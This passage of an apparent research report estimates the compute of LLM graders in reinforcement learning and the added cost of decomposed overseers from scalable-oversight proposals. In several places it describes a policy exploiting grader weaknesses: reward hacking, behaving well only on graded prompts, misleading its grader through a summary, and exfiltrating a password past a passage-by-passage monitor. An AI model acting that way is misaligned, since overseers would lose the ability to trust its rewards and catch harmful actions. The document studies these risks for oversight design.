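The name of a training method can also mislead readers about whether it uses a judge model. Kojic and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and write that every prompt has a programmatic check, but their graders include an LLM judge. NVIDIA uses the same name for stages with three judge models.

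The compute used by judges rented through an API is even harder to measure. The main *RubricEM* run used 10,368 H100 GPU-hours for the policy. It started on 32 GPUs and dropped to 16 after a week because the API was limiting the run's speed. Keeping all 32 for the full 20 days would have taken 15,360 GPU-hours. The published total leaves out the judge's computation but includes any time the policy's GPUs spent waiting for it. The 1,415 machine-hours that Plesner and colleagues report also cover only policy training.

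Even when a judge runs in the same cluster, its work may not show up in logs of elapsed time if it overlaps with other stages, as *RPEG* (2026) describes. Ultra's training is asynchronous, and NVIDIA says rollout generation usually determines how long a step takes, so Ultra's judges may add little or no time to each step.

None of the shares in the table include the compute used to build the grader. Liu and colleagues list data annotation, training and maintenance among the costs of reward models. When a grader serves several runs, those runs share these costs.

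### Disclosure by leading developers

Zhao and colleagues cite DeepSeek-R1, Zhipu's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 as leading models trained with GenRMs, to show that the practice is spreading. They don't give GPU, token or cost figures for the grading.

The table has no figures from DeepSeek, Zhipu, Moonshot, OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and no outside estimates of their grading compute from groups such as Epoch AI. These developers may still have published something on the subject, and their absence from the table is not evidence that their grading takes little compute or a lot.

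Of the large models in the table, NVIDIA's have the most detailed hardware figures for judges. In its technical report on Ultra, NVIDIA writes that judge workers had their own role in the production jobs, alongside training, generation and Gym workers. The judges in the recipes therefore reflect how NVIDIA organised its real runs, even if the node counts differ.

The missing developers matter because one cause of high grading shares, a judge much larger than the policy, can't apply to their largest models. Lightning's GenRM has 18 times as many active parameters as its policy, and the GenRM in the run by Wu and colleagues is 48 times as large as the policy. A developer training its largest model has no judge that much larger to use. Grading could still take a large share of such a run if the judge reasons at length or is called many times per rollout. The table can't show how often that happens.

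### How the available evidence may mislead

Open recipes probably overstate the compute used for grading, because they reserve whole nodes, often round up, and count the judges' idle time. Recipes that leave the judge on another cluster understate it.

Researchers who build a system have an incentive to show the bottleneck it removes. *RollArt* argues for serverless grading with an example in which reward GPUs are idle most of the time, which makes reserved graders look wasteful and the work of grading look small. Zhao and colleagues have the opposite incentive, because moving GPUs between roles is most useful when grading is a heavy workload. They let GenRMs write at length about math problems that a rule also checked, so their grading shares are probably high for math training, though they may be realistic for tasks that no rule can check.

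Papers on faster generation, by contrast, can make the grading share look too small. *History Rhymes* measured models trained with mainly rule-based rewards, which need very little grading. *RollArt* reports a profile in which generation takes 54% of a step, partly to argue against treating such workloads as typical.

Grading probably takes a larger share of elapsed time in small academic runs than in larger ones. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on a single workstation GPU, with one prompt and six rollouts per update. The judge runs on the servers of Groq, a company that sells access to models, and makes a separate call for each criterion. These calls take most of the elapsed time, partly because the batch is so small that the system has little else to do while it waits. Since the local GPU does none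 of the judging, grading's share of the run's own GPU-hours is zero.

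## What a decomposed overseer would add

With a decomposed overseer, only the grader splits its work into many small questions. The policy reasons from the prompt to its final answer as usual. Because the policy runs without the grader after training, decomposition adds compute only to training.

### Where the proposal comes from

The idea comes from research on training models for tasks that people can't evaluate unaided. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model and combining the answers. The model then trains on the combined answers until it can give them directly, and the next round uses the improved model. For example, if the person had to compare two designs for a public transit system, the copies could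 estimate costs, compare usefulness and look for risks, and the person would decide how much each matters.

Christiano and colleagues use the decomposition only to produce training data, then discard it. The trained model may reach its answers in a completely different way, which they consider important because solving the parts of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering it as a whole.

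In their experiments, the model learned to imitate the team's answers, but they expected many important applications to turn the team's judgments into a reward instead. *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework* (William_S, 2019) describes that version, in which the policy proposes an answer, the team scores it, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. In a comment on the post, Christiano says the training step is usually intended to be reinforcement learning.

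The research organisation Ought studied a closely related idea called factored cognition. Ought's *Factored Cognition* defines it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It asks readers to imagine that they have 15 minutes to answer a question and could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each of which might have 100 assistants of its own. Ought's tutorial of the same title contrasts systems in which people supervise each reasoning step with systems trained end to end on final results. A decomposed overseer combines the two, since people can inspect the grader's steps while the policy trains end to end.

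*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed recursive reward modelling, in which trained assistants help a person evaluate the next, more capable model. If that model writes novels, the assistants could summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess how the characters develop. The proposal assumes that, for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it.

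### How much overhead is acceptable

Safety researchers have worried about the cost of such methods from the start. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano (2017) set the goal of an aligned system nearly as efficient as the one it replaces, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to "skimp" on alignment. Leike and colleagues likewise wanted aligned agents to have no disadvantage in cost or performance. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) requires only that a team with a reasonable lead be able to use the training method without losing that lead.

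In Arbital's *ai control on cheap*, an undated essay, Christiano suspects that society can coordinate well enough for aligned AI to be 10% more expensive, or maybe even twice as expensive. Regulation could help by making every developer bear the same overhead. He still recommends aiming for no overhead, because many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies may turn out to be completely impractical.

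*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people could eventually understand most of a model's actions if they spent long enough on each, so the main question is how much oversight a developer can afford per action. If larger models learn more from each reward, the best strategy may be to buy far fewer rewards and spend much more on each. A high cost per rollout would then not necessarily make the total cost high.

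The experiments by Christiano and colleagues came out at the upper end of the range in the Arbital essay. On five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path in a graph, amplification took about twice as much compute per question as ordinary supervised training. Producing each training answer took 3 to 10 calls to the model and the same number to a second model that stood in for the person. Compute only doubled because the trainer used each answer about ten times. If it had used each answer once, amplification would have taken about 11 times as much compute as supervised training. Reinforcement learning usually grades fresh rollouts and trains on them once or a few times.

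### Thirty questions about one rollout

Consider again the 30,000-token rollout and a judge the same size as the policy. A single judge that reads the rollout and writes 1,000 tokens processes 31,000. Suppose a decomposed overseer asks 30 sub-questions instead, one for each 1,000 tokens of the rollout, and answers each in 500 tokens. The total depends mostly on how much each call has to read:

- If every call rereads everything, the overseer processes 30 × (30,000 + 500) = 915,000 tokens.
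- If each call reads only its own 1,000 tokens and a 1,000-token summary of the rest, it processes 30 × (1,000 + 1,000 + 500) = 75,000.
- If every call has the full rollout but prefix caching lets them share one reading of it, the overseer processes 30,000 + 30 × 500 = 45,000.

The next table also gives GPU time, on the earlier assumption that writing a token takes three times as long as reading one.

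| Grader | Tokens processed | Ratio to rollout, tokens | Ratio to rollout, GPU time | GPU time compared with single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 31,000 | 1.03 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 30 calls, each rereads everything | 915,000 | 30.5 | 10.5 | 29 |
| 30 calls, each reads a passage and a summary | 75,000 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 30 calls with full context and prefix caching | 45,000 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

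These figures exclude the calls that choose the questions and combine the answers. A fixed formula can combine the answers with almost no compute, as in a rubric grader. Using a model that reads all 30 answers would add at least 15,000 tokens.

The summary scheme's total of 75,000 tokens leaves out the compute needed to write the summary. If a model of the same size reads the rollout and writes a 1,000-token summary, the total rises to 106,000 tokens, or 3.5 times the rollout. The policy could write the summary itself, but it could then mislead its grader.

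Prefix caching appears to need the least compute, but the calculation leaves out attention over the cached text. Each token of an answer must still attend to all 30,000 tokens of the rollout. With attention included, Singh's formula gives the overseer 1.6 times the rollout's arithmetic for Llama-3-70B, instead of 1.5.

The effect on GPU time is larger. The overseer would write 15,000 answer tokens with 30,000 tokens in the cache. The policy wrote twice as many tokens with half as much cached text on average, so both reread about the same amount of cache. On H100s with batches of 64, grading would take about 62 GPU-seconds and the rollout 64. An inference engine that fetches the shared cache once for all 30 calls would avoid most of the overseer's rereading.

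Christiano and colleagues made a similar saving in 2018. Their model processed the shared context once and reused the result for all the questions about it, which made training about ten times as fast.

### Longer rollouts

If the overseer keeps asking one question per 1,000 tokens, the number of calls grows with the rollout. When each call also rereads everything, the tokens processed grow with the square of the rollout's length:

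tokens = (*R* / 1,000) × (*R* + 500)

where *R* is the length of the rollout. This is 10.5 times the rollout at 10,000 tokens, 30.5 times at 30,000 and 100.5 times at 100,000. The other schemes stay at 2.5 and 1.5 times, although attention over cached text also grows with the square of the length, just as it does when the policy writes the rollout. With a fixed number of questions, even full rereading grows only in proportion to length.

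The summary scheme therefore scales well, but it can miss problems that no single passage contains. Suppose an agent copies a password into a variable near the start of a rollout and sends that variable to an outside server 20,000 tokens later. Each passage may look harmless, and the connection is visible only if the summary mentions the variable. The scheme can miss an error in a proof in the same way if a late step depends on a condition that an early step dropped.

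Training makes such gaps more serious, because the policy earns rewards for whatever the grader overlooks. Leike and colleagues warn that if the decomposition leaves out an aspect, the new agent may optimise that aspect in an undesirable direction. They suggest having one agent propose the questions and another look for omissions, which adds more calls.

### From grading compute to total compute

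Let the whole training run use one unit of compute, of which grading takes a share *s*. Rollouts and weight updates take the remaining 1 − *s*. If decomposed grading costs *k* times as much as the current grading and replaces it, the new total is:

(1 − *s*) + *ks* = 1 + *s*(*k* − 1)

The table uses the grading shares for NVIDIA's student RLVR stage (7.8%), NVIDIA's RLHF teacher (25%), and Zhao and colleagues' 7B run (37.5%). In the worked example, *k* is about 3 for the summary scheme and about 30 for full rereading, or about 10 if each full-rereading call asks three questions.

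| Current grading share | *k* = 3 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 1.16 | 1.70 | 3.26 |
| 25% | 1.50 | 3.25 | 8.25 |
| 37.5% | 1.75 | 4.38 | 11.9 |

For *k* = 3, all the totals are below Christiano's limit of twice the compute, but none stays within a 10% increase. To stay within 10%, decomposed grading could use at most 2.3 times as much compute as the current grading in the first row, and 1.3 times as much in the last.

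The table covers only reinforcement learning, but the limits in the Arbital essay concern the cost of AI as a whole. If reinforcement learning accounts for a share *r* of all the compute used to build and run a model, the overseer multiplies that total by 1 + *rs*(*k* − 1). With *r* at 20%, the 8.25 in the table becomes 2.45. A widely used model has a smaller *r* because serving it to users takes more compute, and the overseer adds nothing to the compute used for serving.

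The value of *k* also depends on the current grader. In the worked example, the single judge reads the whole rollout. A judge that reads only a 1,000-token final answer and writes 1,000 tokens takes 4,000 units of GPU time. An overseer that examines the full reasoning takes 75,000 units with prefix caching and 945,000 without, so relative to that judge, *k* would be 19 or 236. NVIDIA's GenRM for Nemotron 3 Nano read only final answers. If Ultra's does too, the first two rows may greatly understate the compute needed to examine the reasoning.

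### Using idle reward GPUs

The shares in the table come from allocated GPU-hours, and some of the reserved GPUs have time to spare. If the current grader keeps its GPUs busy for a fraction *u* of the time, the same GPUs could in principle do 1/*u* times as much work. The operator needs more of them only when *ku* is greater than 1, and the factor on allocated GPU-hours is then:

1 + *s*(*ku* − 1)

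With a grading share of 25% and grading GPUs that are busy half the time, the totals in the middle row fall from 1.50, 3.25 and 8.25 to 1.13, 2.00 and 4.50. The software-engineering run in *RollArt* is an extreme case. If its 7.4% utilisation means busy time, the reward GPUs could do 13 times as much grading without more hardware. At that run's 12.5% grading share and *k* = 30, the total would then be 1.15 instead of 4.6.

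These are best cases, because they assume the overseer can use every idle second. To use the time before rollouts finish, it would have to start grading parts of them, as SeekJudge does, or grade one batch while the policy generates the next.

Sharing a GenRM among training runs, as NVIDIA's recipe allows, leaves less idle time for extra questions. The GPUs in Zhao and colleagues' 7B run were probably already fairly busy with grading, so the bottom row would fall less than the others.

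### Smaller models and shared calls

In iterated amplification, copies of the model itself answer the sub-questions. Narrow questions may not need such a large model. If a model a tenth of the size could answer them with a tenth of the compute, *k* would fall from 30 to 3, and a pipeline that spends 25% of its compute on grading would need 1.5 times its current compute instead of 8.25 times.

The actual saving would probably be smaller. A similar change in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* gave a 3.3-fold saving, which here would reduce *k* from 30 to about 9 and the total to 3.0. The operator would still need a capable model to choose the questions, and perhaps to combine the answers.

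Putting several questions in one call reduces how often the overseer rereads the rollout. With three questions per call and no caching, the overseer in the example makes 10 calls and processes 10 × (30,000 + 1,500) = 315,000 tokens, about a third as many as before. With all 30 questions in one call, it processes 45,000, the same as with prefix caching. Batching and caching remove the same repeated reading, so their savings don't multiply. Once the calls share a cached rollout, most of the remaining GPU time goes to writing the answers, and batching doesn't reduce that time unless it makes the answers shorter.

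Batching also loses some of the independence that decomposition is supposed to provide, because an early answer in a call can influence later ones. It can also produce more tied rewards, as it did with rubrics. Prefix caching is therefore better when the inference engine supports it.

### Decomposing only some of the prompts

An operator can use the overseer for a fraction *f* of the prompts that a model currently grades and keep the old grader for the rest. If these prompts cost as much to grade as the others, the factor is:

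1 + *sf*(*k* − 1)

This gives the largest share of prompts that an operator could decompose on a fixed budget:

| Current grading share | *k* = 3, total up 10% | *k* = 30, total up 10% | *k* = 30, total doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 64% | 4.4% | 44% |
| 25% | 20% | 1.4% | 14% |
| 37.5% | 13% | 0.9% | 9% |

If the policy could distinguish the prompts the overseer grades, it might learn to behave well only on those, so the choice should be random or at least hard to predict. The Arbital essay argues that a strong agent needs very little feedback in principle, but that the need to guard against adversarial errors limits how rarely an operator can consult the overseer.

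The operator should choose whole prompts for the overseer to grade, not individual rollouts, because GRPO compares each reward with the others for the same prompt. Suppose a prompt has eight equally good rollouts. The old grader would give each one 0.8, and the overseer, which detects more faults, would give each one 0.6. If each grader scores four, the average is 0.7 and the standard deviation is 0.1, so the four scored by the old grader get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The trainer would then reinforce whatever the old grader's four happened to have in common.

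If the overseer scores all eight rollouts, each gets a reward of 0.6, so every advantage is correctly zero. Different prompts can have different graders because GRPO never directly compares rewards across prompts.

The Arbital essay has another way to consult the overseer rarely. Every rollout gets a reward *R* from an inexpensive grader. In a random fraction *ε* of cases, the overseer also produces its own reward *A*, and the trainer adds a correction of (*A* − *R*)/*ε*. The average reward is then:

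*R* + *ε* × (*A* − *R*)/*ε* = *A*

The policy therefore trains on the overseer's judgment on average, and total compute is 1 + *sεk*. With a 25% grading share, *k* = 30 and *ε* = 10%, the total is 1.75. The method suits overseers that use a great deal of compute. The essay's hypothetical overseer makes hundreds of queries to assistants as capable as the policy, which would take too much compute to do for every rollout.

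The corrections are noisy, and GRPO handles them poorly. If ten equally good rollouts have *R* = 0.6 and *A* = 0.5, and the overseer checks one, that rollout's correction is −0.1/0.1 = −1. Its reward becomes −0.4 while the others keep 0.6. The standard deviation is 0.3, so the checked rollout gets an advantage of −3 and the others get +0.33 each. The errors average out over many random checks, but they can outweigh real differences in quality within a group. The essay's suggested remedy is to train a model to predict *A*, so that the corrections are small.

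Wang and colleagues' CW-GRPO avoids mixing scales in a different way, because its judge only redistributes the advantage within a successful rollout. An operator could use an overseer this way on only some rollouts without distorting the comparison. This only works for tasks whose outcomes a rule can check, and those tasks need a decomposed overseer least.

### Escalating doubtful cases

Random selection uses much of the overseer's compute on rollouts that the old grader already scores correctly. An operator could instead escalate only the rollouts whose scores are doubtful. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tests this on two benchmarks for judges, LLMBar and JudgeBench. A fast decision model judges every item, and Anthropic's Claude Opus judges the items where the fast model has low confidence.

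The last column applies the same escalation rates to a decomposed overseer, assuming a 25% grading share, *k* = 30, and a first stage that uses as much compute as the current grader. Without escalation, the total would be 8.25.

| First stage | Benchmark | Items escalated | Accuracy with escalation | Accuracy of Opus alone | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | LLMBar | 10% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 1.75 |
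| pplx-decider 1.2 | LLMBar | 17% | 91.7% | 91.7% | 2.3 |
| Kev-4B | LLMBar | 80% | Within 1 point of Opus | 91.7% | 7.0 |
| pplx-decider 1.2 | JudgeBench | 41% | 91.5% | 94.4% | 4.1 |
| Jev 1.14 | JudgeBench | 60% | 92.3% | 94.4% | 5.5 |
| Kev-4B | JudgeBench | 67% | 5 points below Opus | 94.4% | 6.0 |

Escalation saves a lot when the first stage is strong and can flag its likely errors, but little when the first stage is weak. Kev-4B, for instance, escalates every item on which its verdict changes when the two answers are swapped. Its choices of what to escalate gave accuracy 1.5 to 5 points higher than escalating the same number of items at random, but most items still had to be escalated.

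The need to grade a whole group alike makes the saving smaller in GRPO. Suppose each rollout has a 10% chance of being doubtful, independently of the others, and one doubtful rollout sends its whole group to the overseer. In a group of 16, the chance of escalation is:

1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%

The total for the first row would then be 7.1 instead of 1.75. Real doubts probably cluster on difficult prompts, so fewer groups would need the overseer. Even so, an operator can't use the single-item escalation rate as an estimate of *f*.

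*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to avoid this. It estimates advantages from comparisons between pairs of responses and sends only the uncertain pairs to a strong judge. Because both graders pick the better response in a pair, a stricter grader doesn't lower the scores of the rollouts it sees. At equal cost, this was significantly more accurate than calling the judge at random, and it also improved the policies in online training. The graders may still differ in what they prefer, and large groups have many pairs to compare.

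All these methods use the first grader's uncertainty to decide which groups to escalate. If a policy finds a kind of bad answer that the first grader approves with high confidence, those answers will never reach the overseer. A developer would therefore still need to send some groups to the overseer at random.

### Delay from sequential levels

Whether the calls run in parallel affects the delay but not the formulas for total compute. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* separates these two constraints. An overseer may produce too few judgments for its budget or produce them too late, and late rewards make online training less effective.

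Suppose each call takes 10 seconds. An overseer with one level of decomposition makes one call to choose the questions, answers them all in parallel, and makes another call to combine the answers, which takes 30 seconds in total. Each further level adds one round of splitting and one of combining, so three levels take 70 seconds. If there are 30 questions and each depends on the previous answer, the overseer has to answer them one after another, and a single level takes 320 seconds.

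The delay matters mainly for the last rollout of a batch, since the overseer can grade the others while that one is still being generated. In a 1,000-second step like the one Ai2 describes for Olmo 3, waiting 70 seconds at the end would lengthen the step by 7%, and waiting 320 seconds by 32%. If the other GPUs are idle during the wait, allocated GPU-hours rise by the same percentages, on top of the compute for the overseer's calls. An asynchronous system can avoid this idle time.

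Extra levels also multiply the calls. Splitting each of 30 questions into 30 more leads to 900 calls at the bottom level, and Ought's 100 assistants with 100 assistants each would make 10,000. Christiano and colleagues avoided this growth by decomposing each question only once per round of training. The model had already learned to answer the sub-questions directly, so it didn't have to split them again. They also generated the training answers on a parallel worker, and training took no longer than without amplification. However, a grader that improves this way has to train alongside the policy, and *k* doesn't include that training.

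### When the policy is stronger than the grader

The compute saved by using small models depends on whether low-compute graders are still good enough when the policy is more capable than they are. The experiment by Plesner and colleagues doesn't settle this, because the low-compute graders that worked were more capable than the policies they graded.

Random errors do little damage to training. Plesner and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on code came within about one point of the normal result when up to 20% of the test outcomes were randomly wrong. Random errors don't consistently reward any one behaviour, so they partly cancel out over many rollouts.

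A consistent weakness is more dangerous, because training rewards the policy for finding it. Leike and colleagues describe an agent trained on an Atari game with a fixed reward model. Its reward-model score kept rising while its actual game score plummeted. A stronger policy can presumably find more such weaknesses, as NVIDIA saw with its larger models.

Plesner and colleagues cite a proof that a judge no stronger than the system it evaluates can at most halve the number of ground-truth labels needed. The result is about evaluating models, not training them, but it suggests that a weak judge is a poor substitute for reliable labels.

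A decomposed overseer might escape this problem because the combined system can be stronger than any model in it. Christiano and colleagues point out that the collaboration doesn't have to be efficient, since ten copies that together perform only 10% better than one still provide a useful training signal. Small models could then be adequate for the sub-questions even if they would fail as the only judge. But in these experiments, a hand-written algorithm split each problem into parts, so they don't show whether anyone can decompose realistic tasks well enough to grade a stronger policy.

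The overseer may also need more compute as the policy improves. In a comment on William_S's post, Wei Dai argues that training for long enough would find an answer that exploits the amplified model. William_S hopes to prevent this by letting the overseer spend more compute on each new answer as training continues, but says the idea still needs to be worked out. If *k* rose steadily from 3 to 30 during a run with a 25% grading share, it would average 16.5, and the run would use 4.9 times its original compute.

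Errors in the sub-answers can also accumulate, which Leike and colleagues consider an important open question. If a verdict requires all 30 answers to be right and each is right 99% of the time, the verdict is right only 74% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise this to 99% if the errors were independent. With prefix caching, the extra answers would raise grading's GPU time from 75,000 units to 165,000. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.
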